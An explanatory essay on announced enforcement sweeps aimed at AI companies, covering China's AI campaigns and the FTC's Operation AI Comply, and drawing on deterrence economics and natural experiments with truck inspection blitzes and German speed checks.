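# Announced enforcement sweeps as a tool for changing how companies deploy AI

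## What an announced enforcement sweep is

An enforcement sweep is a regulator's coordinated check of many firms for one kind of breach within a limited period. Consumer authorities sweep online shops for hidden delivery charges, and transport inspectors sweep highways for trucks with bad brakes. In an announced sweep, the regulator makes the subject and timing public before the checks begin. Regulators have recently begun using sweeps to check what companies claim about their AI products, whether they label the products' output and, in some countries, how they train and test the products.

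An announced enforcement sweep is a limited period in which a regulator publicly concentrates its checks on one practice. A sweep might change firms more than a rule that is always in force, because a regulator with few inspectors cannot enforce a rule everywhere at once, and checking one practice hard and in public may get the attention of managers who never think about the statute. But a firm that knows when the checks start and stop can relax the rest of the time.

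### Notice, end date and target

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) defines sweeps as "concerted investigations of consumer markets through simultaneous coordinated control actions", which look for breaches of consumer law. Under Article 29, the participating authorities may use their ordinary investigation powers, such as demanding documents, entering premises or buying a product under a cover identity to test it. The definition does not require them to warn anyone beforehand or publish anything afterwards. Someone who knows only that a sweep took place therefore knows very little about what the firms expected. Those expectations depend on whether notice came before the checks, whether the operation had an end date, and how narrowly the regulator named its target.

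These features vary separately, as truck inspections in North America show. Inspectors there hold four big roadside "blitzes" a year. According to Gordon (2022), in *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz*, the organisers announce the dates of three of them months ahead but publish the inspectors' focus for all four. Two events in 2026 had the same focus, brake drums and rotors. Inspectors in 47 jurisdictions held the first as a surprise on 14 April (Truckers News, *574 vehicles placed out of service during one-day brake inspection blitz*, 2026). The second, Brake Safety Week, was set for 23–29 August, and trucking firms could read about it eleven weeks ahead in J. J. Keller's *Stop right there! Brake Safety Week is near* (2026).

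The amount of notice also varies. In February 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), named AI misuse as a central focus of its campaigns for the year (China Daily, 2025). The AI campaign began about two months later. Other campaigns start on the day the regulator announces them. In 2026, for example, the CAC launched a two-month campaign against malicious hype about companies "effective immediately". Even then, many firms get some warning because the regulator can't inspect them all at once. A firm inspected in the sixth week has had more than a month to prepare.

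A sweep's target can be narrow or broad. DLA Piper's *China Launches Six Month Enforcement Campaign Targeting Advertising Cautionary Statements* (2026) describes a narrow one. China's market regulator set out six priorities, all about disclosures and warnings in advertisements, such as small print that takes back an offer made in large print. An advertiser can check its ads against that list and fix them. China's 2026 AI campaign is much broader, so a company would have more trouble working out what to change. It covers disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade output that officials call "digital swill", according to *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

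The same features separate a pre-announced sweep from four other things that regulators do.

| Type | Notice before the checks | End date | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-announced sweep | Yes | Yes, usually public | A practice or list of practices, named at the start |
| Publicised batch of cases | No | None; each case runs its course | Public only once the cases are |
| Surprise inspection wave | Not of the date, sometimes of the focus | Yes, often the same day | Usually narrow |
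| Information-gathering inquiry | The order to reply is the notice | A deadline for answers | Named companies, listed questions |
| Standing rule | The text of the law | None | Everyone the law covers |

China's AI campaigns are sweeps announced in advance. The notice of 30 April 2025 announced a three-month campaign and the subjects of its two phases, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the campaign. The notice of 30 April 2026 announced a four-month campaign.

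The best-known American operation, Operation AI Comply, was a publicised batch of cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) unveiled it in September 2024 and called it a "law enforcement sweep". But the FTC had already brought the five cases it presented that day, one of them in June, and had not announced a period for the companies to fix problems first.

The brake inspections of 14 April 2026 are an example of a surprise wave. The FTC opened an information-gathering inquiry in 2025 when it ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers, using a power meant for studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. The European Union has had a standing rule since 2 August 2026, when its AI Act began to require companies to make clear that a chatbot or an image is AI (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on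 AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

A sweep needs a standing rule to enforce. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and its 2026 campaign included checks on whether companies were applying them. The useful comparison is therefore between ordinary, year-round enforcement of a rule and the same enforcement with a burst of announced checks added.

### What a sweep can reach in an AI company

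Marketing claims are the easiest thing to check because companies publish them. DoNotPay, one of the firms in Operation AI Comply, publicly advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Labels and disclosures are nearly as visible, at least where users are supposed to notice them. The Chinese rules also allow for identifiers embedded in a file, which an inspector needs the right software to find.

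Product safeguards are harder to check because an outsider can see them only by trying to defeat them, for example by opening an account, posing as a thirteen-year-old and seeing what the chatbot will discuss. That takes time, and one good answer proves little because the chatbot may answer the same question differently next time.

Outsiders cannot see a company's internal practices. The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and no customer could have learned that from the website. Regulators have to use legal powers or the company's own paperwork to find out. In its orders on chatbots, the FTC asked the seven companies how they test for harm before and after release. The first phase of China's 2026 campaign targeted missing model registrations, weak security review and unsafe training data, according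 to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026).

What a sweep finds depends on how deeply the authorities check. In May 2009 European authorities used a common checklist to review what 369 websites selling electronic goods told customers. According to a European Commission briefing carried by EUbusiness, 44% of the sites complied. Three countries also did mystery shopping at 21 sites, ordering goods, returning them and waiting for the refund. Only seven of the 21 obeyed all the laws. With so few sites the two rates are hardly comparable, but the mystery shopping found different faults, mainly late or missing refunds, which the authorities could not have found by reading web pages. An AI product can similarly have a perfect disclosure on the screen but poor safeguards behind it.

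### What a firm may do about it

Suppose a company's image generator does not label its pictures, and the company learns that a three-month enforcement campaign on labelling is about to begin. It could add labels and keep them (lasting correction), or add them and remove them once the campaign ends (temporary correction). It could suspend the generator until the inspectors have finished (avoidance). It could add a mark that passes the inspectors' checklist but is too faint for viewers to notice (cosmetic compliance). Or it could do nothing and gamble that it won't be inspected.

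Some truckers openly avoid announced inspections. "3 day fishing time is here", one wrote of an announced inspection week, in a comment that Gordon quotes. Whether a firm avoids inspection or complies seems to depend a good deal on what each would cost it. *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns* (Balthrop, 2023) found that small firms, which can park a truck cheaply, tended to stay away from announced blitzes, while firms with cheaper compliance and costlier avoidance improved. By that logic, an AI company might well withdraw a minor feature for a few weeks, since that may only require changing a setting, but it would be much less willing to withdraw its main source of revenue.

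An inspector who visits a company during the campaign has to return later to find out whether a correction lasted. The inspector also needs a deeper test to tell whether the correction was real or cosmetic.

*ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, reports that ten leading AI developers "have made, or committed to make" changes after an intervention by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. An inspector can check the changes already made, but a commitment may still end in any of the responses above, including doing nothing.

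### Specific, general and residual deterrence

The terms for the effects of a sweep come from criminology. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police, defines a crackdown as a sudden and dramatic increase in police presence, sanctions and threats of arrest. The Center observes that some people stop offending only after the police catch and punish them, while others stop when they hear about the crackdown.

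Specific deterrence is the effect of enforcement on those the authorities catch, and general deterrence is its effect on everyone else. DoNotPay, for example, agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its service could replace a professional. If it then kept its advertising honest for fear of a second case, that was specific deterrence. If another seller of legal chatbots read the news and toned down its website, that was general deterrence, and it cost the FTC nothing extra.

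General deterrence depends on people hearing about the enforcement. The police guide lists publicity as one of the three basic elements of a crackdown, and says that the risk people perceive matters, to some extent, more than the risk they actually run. Publicity may have had this effect in the European sweep of electronics shops. Some traders fixed their websites after inspectors had looked at them but before any authority had contacted the traders, and the Commission's briefing gives press coverage as a possible reason.

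Residual deterrence is better compliance that continues after the intense period has ended. The police guide reports that it does occur, but that in most studies the gains faded rather quickly, occasionally before the crackdown was over, because the police slackened or the offenders adapted. Unlike a street offender who stays off a corner for a month, a company that has put labelling into its product would have to do further work to stop complying. Some AI companies might therefore go on complying simply to avoid that work, even if they didn't fear the regulator. A company that complied by changing one setting would not have this reason to continue.

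### Why a tally is not a compliance rate

Regulators usually report the results of a sweep as counts of what they caught. The first phase of China's 2025 campaign dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. The first phase in 2026 dealt with over 14,000, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The increase may reflect worse behavior by companies, more AI products, more officials looking for them, or the special channel for public complaints that the regulator had opened in 2026. In the second phase, 5.61 million items of content were removed and more than 2,400 websites and apps were dealt with, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Without knowing how many products officials checked and roughly how they chose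 them, we can't tell from these totals what share of companies obeyed the rules.

Dividing by the number of checks helps only partly. CVSA, the alliance of inspectors that runs the brake campaigns, gives both counts and failure rates in its *Brake Safety Campaign Results*. Inspectors took 2,296 trucks off the road in the announced week of 2025, against 398 on that year's surprise day. Most of that gap comes from the number of inspections, 15,175 against 4,569, but the failure rates also differed, at 15.1% and 8.7%.

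CVSA's results allow a comparison between the surprise day and the announced week for seven years between 2018 and 2025. The surprise day had the lower brake failure rate in four of those years and the higher rate in three, so the results don't show that notice makes brakes worse. The rate on the 2026 surprise day was 14.3%, close to that of the 2025 announced week. The comparison is imperfect because the two events fall at different times of year and inspectors may not pick trucks at random. Most importantly, the figures leave out trucks whose owners keep them off the road during the inspections. Similarly, if a company withdrew an AI app for the length of a campaign, the app would not be counted, and the breach rate among the remaining apps could fall even if no company had fixed anything.

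A proper measurement would take the rate of breach before, during and after the sweep, with the same checklist each time, both among firms that the regulator swept and among similar firms that it did not. The estimate of the effect is then

(swept firms after − swept firms before) − (unswept firms after − unswept firms before).

Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the change that would have happened without the sweep. Among the electronics shops, the share of compliant websites rose from 44% to 84%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If the share among shops outside the sweep had risen from 44% to 60% over the same months, perhaps because a popular web-shop program had added the missing notices, the sweep would account for 24 of those 40 points. The figures for shops outside the sweep are invented, because the Commission's briefing has none.

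General deterrence makes the comparison harder, because if firms outside the sweep hear of it and improve too, the formula subtracts that improvement and understates the sweep's effect. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that the news does not reach or does not concern, perhaps firms in another country, but such firms are less like the ones in the sweep. Researchers also need to take the "before" measurement before the regulator announces the sweep. Firms may start to change on the day of the announcement, and a baseline from the first day of checking would then already include some of the improvement.

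## What deterrence theory predicts

Economists usually explain deterrence by comparing what a firm gains from breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people decide whether to break the law in the same way that they make other choices. A person offends if the offence promises more than the best other use of the same time and money. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, the condition for breaking a rule is

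gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a firm earns $18,000 a month from an unlawful feature and faces a 10% risk each month of a $100,000 penalty. Its expected loss is $10,000 a month, so it keeps the feature. Doubling either the risk or the penalty would raise the expected loss to $20,000, and the firm would drop the feature. The two changes have the same effect on this firm, but Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, and people who like risk respond more to a greater chance of conviction.

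Raising the penalty is cheaper than hiring more inspectors, since changing a statute costs almost nothing. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are severe, and an agency often can't set its own maximum fine. An agency with a fixed fine and a fixed number of inspectors can still decide when and where to send them.

### Why concentrating checks can work

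Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, imagine a population of 100 people. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and cannot tell the two halves apart. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 potential offenders commit a crime and the crime rate is 50%. Now suppose that half of each group has brown eyes, and the police check exactly those 50 people. Only the 25 blue-eyed potential offenders commit crimes, so the crime rate is 25% with the same number of checks.

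Concentration works here because a 50% risk deters nobody, so removing that risk for the blue-eyed people doesn't weaken deterrence. More generally, the police should concentrate checks if the first few deter hardly anyone and later ones deter many, and spread them evenly if each additional check deters fewer people than the one before. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police almost never need more than two levels of checking, a high one for the crackdown and a low one, not necessarily zero, for everyone else. Police with enough officers to apply the high level everywhere have no reason to hold a crackdown.

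For a crackdown to deter people, they have to know about it and be unable to leave the group that the police are checking, as they would be if the group were defined by eye color. The second condition is a problem for sweeps because they concentrate checks in a limited period, and a firm may be able to postpone its breach. An advertiser that holds back a misleading campaign until the sweep is over may lose very little.

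Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when the police should tell drivers where they are. To put numbers on his model, suppose that 10 patrols cover one mile each of a 100-mile road, the fine is $100, and a driver values speeding at $18 a mile. If the patrols hide, the expected fine is $10 a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If the police publish their positions, drivers slow down on those 10 miles. With 20 patrols the advice is the opposite. Hidden patrols now mean an expected fine of $20 and nobody speeds anywhere, while published positions would invite speeding on the other 80 miles. Announcing is better when

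K × G/Z < V < K,

where K is the fine, G the number of patrols, Z the miles of road and V the value of speeding on one mile. So the case for announcing checks depends on inspectors being scarce.

Belgian police have run announced speed checks for years. They name a stretch of highway and a six-hour window, but they hide the radar and don't say which direction they will monitor. Eeckhout and colleagues analysed records from the province of East Flanders for 2000 to 2003. On one highway, an announcement raised a driver's risk of meeting an active radar from under 1% to about 20%. The share of drivers who were speeding, about 3%, fell by a relative 5% to 15.5%, depending on the statistical model. Drivers responded to a temporary, public increase in risk, but most speeders carried on even though the risk had risen more than twentyfold, perhaps because many had not heard the announcement.

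### One hundred firms and 120 checks

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical market of 100 firms that each gain $18,000 a month from an unlawful AI feature. The penalty is $100,000, the regulator can make 120 checks a year, and for now a firm can comply only by switching the feature off.

If the regulator spreads its checks evenly, it makes 10 a month. Each firm then has a 10% chance of being checked each month, the expected penalty is $10,000, and all 100 firms offend all year. Suppose the regulator instead makes 20 checks a month for six months and none for the other six. The expected penalty during the sweep is $20,000, so every firm switches the feature off for those six months and turns it back on for the other six. This cuts the total months of offending across all firms from 1,200 to 600.

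Concentrating the checks further would be a mistake because any monthly risk above 18% is enough to stop the feature. A regulator that made all 120 checks in one month would stop it for that month only.

The six-month sweep also brings in no fines, because no firm is offending when the inspectors come. With even checks, the regulator fines 10 firms a month and collects $12 million a year. A regulator that wants to report large penalties therefore has a reason to prefer even checks, even though they deter nobody. Lazear found the same conflict in tax auditing. When auditors are few, announcing which items they will check deters more cheating, but keeping the list secret brings in more money.

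Firms differ in how much they gain from offending, which makes it wasteful to stop all checks between sweeps. Suppose half of the firms gain only $5,000 a month. Spreading checks evenly deters those 50 firms all year, while the six-month sweep deters them for only half of it, and both plans result in a total of 600 months of offending. The regulator can do better with 114 checks, making 20 a month for three months and six a month for the other nine. The expected penalty in the quiet months is then $6,000, which is enough to deter the firms with the smaller gain. The other 50 firms offend for nine months each, for a total of 450 months.

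### Repair, suspension and relapse

Firms can fix many breaches for less than the income they would otherwise give up. For example, a firm might pay $60,000 once to make its feature lawful and still earn $18,000 a month from it.

Evenly spread checks, which deterred none of the original 100 firms, now work. A firm that keeps offending expects to pay $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, so the $60,000 repair is cheaper. Once it has made the repair, it has no reason to undo it.

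If the regulator instead uses all 120 checks in a single month, every firm is certain of a visit. Offending through that month costs a firm $100,000, repairing the feature costs $60,000, and suspending it costs $18,000. All the firms therefore suspend the feature and bring it back the following month. The regulator has made the monthly risk ten times as great but obtained only one month of compliance, whereas checks spread evenly would have led to permanent repairs.

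If the sweep is short, a firm can save money by suspending the feature instead of repairing it. Suspending it for three months costs $54,000, which is less than the repair, but suspending it for four costs $72,000, which is more. The break-even length is the cost of the repair divided by the monthly gain, or three and a third months. A feature that earned only $2,000 a month would be worth suspending for up to 30 months. If the feature earned $200,000 a month, the firm would pay for the repair even if the sweep lasted only one month. This resembles what Balthrop found among truckers, where the firms that could stay off the road at little cost did so.

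Some compliance costs recur every month. For example, a firm that needed human reviewers at $12,000 a month would employ them only while the expected monthly penalty exceeded that amount. The table compares the firm's cheapest response in each case.

| What the firm can do | 10 checks a month all year | 20 checks a month for six months | One month, with a check at every firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only switch the feature off | Offends all year | Switches it off for six months, then resumes | Switches it off for a month, then resumes |
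| Also repair it once for $60,000 | Repairs it | Repairs it | Switches it off for a month, then resumes |
| Also comply for $12,000 a month | Offends all year | Complies for six months, then relapses | Complies for a month, then relapses |

A sweep therefore has the best chance of producing lasting change when the remedy is a one-off expense and the sweep lasts long enough to make waiting expensive. If compliance costs money every month, a firm that acts only on these calculations will relapse after the sweep ends, however long it lasted. But the sweep can still do some good in that case, since the same number of checks spread evenly over time would achieve nothing.

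These results assume that firms know the risks, look a year ahead and care only about average costs, that inspectors always recognise a breach, and that a repair is permanent. They also assume that firms can switch a feature off and on without losing customers, which is often unrealistic. If a month's suspension drove away customers worth more than $42,000, the firms would prefer to make the repair even in the one-month sweep.

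The regulator can also fine a firm each month it finds a breach. If it could fine each firm only once a year, a firm that offended all year under even checks would have a 72% chance of being fined, and its expected penalty would be about $72,000. Repair would still be cheaper, but only slightly. If the regulator only warned first-time offenders, every firm would do best to wait for its warning.

### Announced and surprise inspections

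In these examples, every firm knows that a six-month sweep is under way, but no firm knows whether or when an inspector will visit. Announcing a sweep in this way makes firms think a check is more likely, but announcing the visit itself also gives the firm time to hide what it is doing.

Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, model a firm that can spend money on avoiding detection. A larger fine gives the firm more reason to do so. They find that the largest possible fine is still best for society when inspections are a surprise, but that a smaller fine may be better when the regulator announces them.

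Neither announced nor surprise inspections always produce more compliance. Dechenaux and Samuel (2019), in *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition*, study a market in which a few firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each also decides whether to comply and how hard to try to hide violations. Whether surprise leads to more compliance depends on the number of firms, the demand for the product and the cost of complying. The effect of larger fines or more frequent inspections also depends on the market, and an increase that helps at one level may do harm at another. Competition probably matters because a firm that skips an expensive safety test can undercut rivals that pay for it, and its profit from doing so depends on how many rivals and customers there are.

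How quickly a firm can hide a breach should also matter. Makofske (2020) found in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* that advance warning of an inspection at Las Vegas restaurants mainly affected violations that staff could fix quickly. A company that knew the exact day of a check could rewrite a false claim on its website in an hour, pass the check, and then restore the claim. A few days' notice would help it less with unsafe training data, which is harder to replace.

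Surprise inspections have a weakness too, since someone may warn the firm in advance. Dechenaux and Samuel (2014), in *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off*, consider a corrupt supervisor who does this in exchange for a bribe. The regulator may be able to end the bribery by inspecting less often, but in one of their examples this reduces compliance unless the regulator also raises the supervisor's pay.

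Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that periodic inspections work best when a worker's effort mainly brings success sooner, and random inspections when it mainly delays failure. Most safety work mainly delays failure. But Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that a predictable cycle can achieve maximum compliance if firms also report their own breaches.

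### What the calculation leaves out

A sweep can make managers think about a rule they had ignored because the ordinary risk was so small, and they may keep complying afterwards because they now have it in mind. Eeckhout and colleagues tested a version of this idea with announced speed checks in Belgium. If the announcements worked by reminding drivers that speed checks exist, drivers should also have slowed down on other roads that day, but they did not. This counts against attention as the explanation for drivers, but a company may be different because a single lawyer who reads about a sweep can send the product team a list of changes.

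Some firms also break a rule because they don't understand it. A small company may not know that it needs test results before it can claim its chatbot is as good as a lawyer, or whether a faint mark satisfies a labeling rule. A regulator can answer such questions by publishing what its inspectors will look for, and the answers are still useful after the sweep ends.

Firms may do only what is on a published checklist. Lazear, writing mainly about school exams, argued that teachers should announce the questions to students who would otherwise learn nothing, but not to students who would otherwise learn everything. Similarly, a checklist would do the most good among firms that had been ignoring the rule, while careful firms might respond by doing less.

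A sweep may also change what firms believe about future enforcement. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) explains why firms might sensibly keep complying after the regulator convicts someone. In its model, a regulator pays a start-up cost whenever it begins inspecting after a break. When the FTC took on privacy offences by large corporations in the late 2000s, for example, it had to pay for a forensics laboratory and new experts. Once it has paid, a regulator has a reason to keep inspecting for a while, because it would have to pay again to restart later. Firms can see convictions but not inspections, so a conviction tells them that the regulator was inspecting, and they become more careful. As time passes without another conviction, they think it increasingly likely that the regulator has stopped, and offending returns to its old level.

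Firms' fear of inspection can fade slowly. Suppose firms think there is an 80% chance that the regulator is still inspecting, and one firm in ten offends. An active inspector would find nothing nine times out of ten, so a quiet month is weak evidence that inspections have stopped. By Bayes' rule, each quiet month multiplies the odds that the regulator is still inspecting by 0.9. If the rate of offending stayed the same, firms would still put the chance at 58% after ten quiet months. In the model, though, more firms offend as their fear fades, so each quiet month becomes stronger evidence that inspections have stopped, and the fear fades faster.

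In Dilmé and Garrett's model, higher start-up costs lengthen the period of good behavior after a conviction, but they also increase offending at other times and can raise average offending over many years. A long period of good behavior therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the regulator is effective.

Their account fits poorly with a sweep that has a published end date, because firms that believe the date do not have to guess whether the inspectors have gone. Those firms might still expect more enforcement than before the sweep if the regulator had acquired something it was likely to use again, such as software for testing chatbots or staff who know the industry.

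People may also give recent events too much weight. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study of the British army in the First World War, in which executions for desertion modestly reduced desertion by English soldiers, although the response did not seem rational. Firms that react this way would comply for a time after a sweep even if their risk had returned to normal.

Bad publicity can add to the penalty. If a fined firm in the example also lost $90,000 of business because customers read about the case, the expected cost of offending under even checks would rise from $10,000 to $19,000 a month, and the firms would switch the feature off without any sweep. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, cites an earlier finding that independent restaurants in Louisville improved their compliance when the review site Yelp began publishing their inspection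 scores. But a sweep may weaken this effect for each firm, because customers are more likely to remember one firm named in a headline than one of several thousand counted in a total.

### If firms learn that sweeps end

Firms that have been through a few sweeps will learn to wait for each one to end. In the example, a firm that expects a one-month sweep every year can suspend its feature each time for $18,000. Repairing it is cheaper only if the firm expects at least four sweeps, so a manager who plans two years ahead will never order the repair. Eeckhout and colleagues report that the criminologist Lawrence Sherman recommended that police publicise crackdowns heavily and then wind them down in secret. He also warned that the bluff could stop working if police used it too often.

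A regulator can get firms to repair a feature without bluffing if the sweep really might continue. Suppose the regulator makes 20 checks a month and decides at random at the end of each month whether to continue, with a 75% chance of another month. The sweep then lasts four months on average. Suspending the feature until the sweep ends would cost a firm $72,000 on average, so the firm repairs it at once. Waiting a month to see whether the sweep ends doesn't help, because if it continues, the firm can again expect four more months.

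At the start, a fixed four-month sweep would have the same effect as a randomly renewed one. But a company that launches an unlawful feature near the end of a fixed sweep can suspend it and wait a few weeks, whereas with random renewal it can't tell how long it would have to wait. Random renewal does less to keep firms paying recurring costs, since they can still stop once they know the sweep is over.

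The regulator can also rotate its sweeps among several rules in no fixed order. The Belgian police rotated their announced checks among stretches of highway and told the researchers that they tried to make the schedule as random as possible. If one-month sweeps covered the same AI feature twice a year on average, suspending the feature each time would cost $36,000 a year, and the repair would pay for itself in 20 months.

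All of this requires the regulator to keep checking after most firms have repaired their products. Further checks will then produce few cases, and an agency that wants cases will be tempted to move on. Firms that foresee this may suspend the feature and wait after all. Dilmé and Garrett doubt that announcements about future enforcement are always credible, and expect firms to judge more by what the regulator has done before. A regulator may therefore have to renew several sweeps before firms believe it will renew the next one.

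## Natural experiments on announced inspections

These predictions are hard to test on real firms because regulators rarely choose at random whom to inspect and when. They often send more inspectors where they already see more violations, which distorts a simple before-and-after comparison. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which the timing of inspections varied for reasons that had little to do with firms' behavior. The most useful ones involve truckers, motorists and coal power plants, and their results differ on how long improvements last.

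### Truck inspections with and without notice

Balthrop and his co-author Alex Scott compared announced and surprise truck inspection blitzes using records of nearly 10 million inspections from 2012 to 2016. Balthrop explained in FreightWaves' *The ‘ingenious strategy’ behind most truckers’ least favorite week of the year* that inspectors carry out about 2 million inspections a year on 3 or 4 million trucks, and some truckers go years without one. During International Roadcheck, an announced three-day blitz, inspectors carry out about 60,000 inspections, which is three or four times the usual daily rate, but most trucks on the road are still not inspected.

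Trucking firms complied more when inspection blitzes were announced in advance. According to Gordon, announcing a blitz on equipment reduced vehicle maintenance violations by 1.8% over the two months around the event. Announcing a blitz on driver rules, such as limits on driving hours, reduced driver violations by 1.2%, but only for two weeks. Surprise blitzes changed neither compliance nor avoidance.

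The difference in duration fits the distinction between one-time and recurring burdens, since a firm replaces worn brakes once but a driver who obeys the limit on hours gives up driving time every day.

Both effects are small, and a lower violation rate during a blitz would not by itself prove that trucks had become safer. Inspectors usually stop trucks with an obvious fault or a poor record, but during Roadcheck, Balthrop said, they "crank that dial all the way up and pull everybody over". The trucks they inspect are closer to average, so the violation rate could fall even if nobody repaired anything. The worst trucks may also be missing from the inspections, since the average age of inspected trucks drops considerably during announced blitzes.

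Other results in the study make these explanations less likely. If stopping more ordinary trucks were enough to lower the violation rate, the rate should also have fallen during surprise blitzes, but it did not. If the improvement came only from companies keeping old trucks off the road, it should have disappeared as soon as those trucks returned, but Balthrop and Scott saw fewer vehicle violations from a month before the blitz to up to a month after it.

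One weakness of comparing announced and surprise blitzes is that they differ in more than notice. The surprise event lasts one day and concentrates on brakes, while Roadcheck lasts three days and covers the whole truck and the driver's records. Firms also can't prepare for a check they don't know about, so it is unsurprising that compliance was no better on the surprise day itself. It is more informative that firms took no better care of their trucks afterwards. A one-day operation that stopped only a small share of all trucks apparently gave the operators of the rest no reason to change.

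Large fleets improved most, according to *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say*, a trade-press report on the 2021 working paper. They pay less per truck to comply, and a firm with thousands of trucks can't simply close for three days. The largest 1% of carriers drove 59% of all truck miles in 2016, so a small improvement among them affects a lot of traffic.

Estimates of how many truckers stayed home differ. Balthrop told FreightWaves that there were about 5% fewer one-truck firms on the road during Roadcheck than on a typical day. Gordon's later summary puts the share of one-truck firms that stay home at 14–16%. The estimates may differ because the higher one compares announced blitzes with surprise ones. Both can be right only if one-truck firms turn up more often in surprise blitzes than on ordinary days, which is possible if inspectors then stop trucks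 they would usually wave through. The researchers may also have changed their method between versions. On either estimate, more than five in six one-truck firms kept driving. Avoidance was slight among other fleets of fewer than six trucks and almost absent among those with a hundred.

Some of the truckers who stayed home were also complying. Mike Crawford, who drives a 1994 Freightliner, told Overdrive (*Roadcheck inspections to avoid or not to avoid*, 2021) that he sits out the blitz every year and has a repair shop go over his truck. He had saved about $5,000 that year, partly for new springs on the front axle. In inspection records, he would look the same as an absent trucker who changed nothing, even though the blitz had led to a safer truck.

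Avoiding inspections becomes more expensive as more firms try it. Transport Topics (2026) reported that rates for one-off shipments jumped during Roadcheck in May 2026, by a third for refrigerated loads, and that analysts attributed the rise to enforcement and parked trucks. A trucker who takes that week off gives up unusually well-paid work, which probably limits how many do it.

Balthrop and Scott measured violations, not accidents, so the benefit in lives is less certain. Balthrop roughly estimated that the inspections cost about $10 million, close to the value economists place on one life. Delays and repairs would add to the cost, and he thought a blitz would pay for itself if it saved a couple of lives.

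### One-day speed checks in Germany

In *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, Bauernschuster and Rekers (2019) counted accidents. In 2012 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia began holding a "Blitzmarathon", a day of mass speed checks, and other states joined later. The police announced the date at least a week ahead and published the speed trap locations a few days before. Local newspapers and radio stations reported these, along with warnings about the dangers of speeding.

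The average county had 24 temporary speed traps on such a day, compared with about six on a normal one. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a driver who covered the average daily distance could expect to pass 2.7 traps, including permanent ones, instead of 1.1. This increase was small compared with the twentyfold rise on the Belgian highway, but it covered a whole state at once.

Not every state took part each time, so Bauernschuster and Rekers could compare counties with checks under way to counties without them. They used police records of 1.5 million accidents from 2011 to 2014 and controlled for weather, school holidays and the day of the week. On the day of the checks, accidents fell by 7.5% and slight injuries by 8.5%. Serious injuries and deaths were too rare for the study to show whether they also fell.

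Accidents were already down by 4.7% in the three days before the checks, as press coverage picked up. Some drivers may have heard that checks were coming but not remembered the date. Others may have taken the warnings seriously for a few days.

Accidents were back at their usual level in the first three days after the checks. The estimates show a small dip four to six days after the checks, but they also show one of the same size about two weeks before, when the police had not yet announced the date. Both dips are probably due to chance.

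The organisers had hoped that information about the dangers of speeding would change how people drive, but the timing suggests that drivers slowed down only for as long as they thought they might be fined. They returned to their old habits when the checks ended, even though newspapers went on writing about the checks for another couple of days. In Bavaria, where the police twice continued the checks for another seven days, accidents stayed about 4% below normal for those days too.

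Very few drivers seem to have avoided the checks the way some truckers do. Bauernschuster and Rekers found no systematic switch to public transport, and road sensors in two regions recorded lower average speeds. Drivers can avoid a fine by slowing down, which is easier than leaving the car at home.

The checks had no effect on people who had held a licence for less than two years. German law punishes these drivers more severely all year round, and the study suggests that they were already careful. If so, the sweep had no effect on them because a strict permanent rule had already changed how they drove. But new drivers also crash because they lack experience, which speed checks don't fix.

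The margins of error on these estimates are probably too small. Bauernschuster and Rekers calculated them as if each of Germany's 402 counties were a separate case, but the 16 states decided whether to take part. Still, it is hard to see how chance would produce a fall that started with the press coverage and continued for exactly as long as the checks did in Bavaria.

In a 2017 Spiegel Online reader poll, 42% of respondents called the checks useless because notorious speeders would start again the next day. Speeding did resume the next day, but the roads had been safer for a day or a week before that.

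### Police crackdowns that outlasted themselves

Sherman, the criminologist who advised police to wind crackdowns down in secret, reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 1990 review of 18 case studies. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the long crackdowns, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the police were still there in force or even imposing more penalties. Only two of the 15 showed a long-term effect.

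Sherman's more surprising result was that, in five studies with data from after the crackdown, deterrence continued well after the police had scaled back. In two of them, the remaining deterrence lasted longer than the crackdown itself.

Slow learning could explain both findings. At the start of a crackdown, people may overestimate their chance of arrest, then become bolder as they see others go unpunished. At the end, they may not notice for some time that the police have gone. Sherman concluded that crackdowns might work better if the police kept them short and moved from target to target, leaving each one before the effect wore off and relying on the deterrence that remained after they left.

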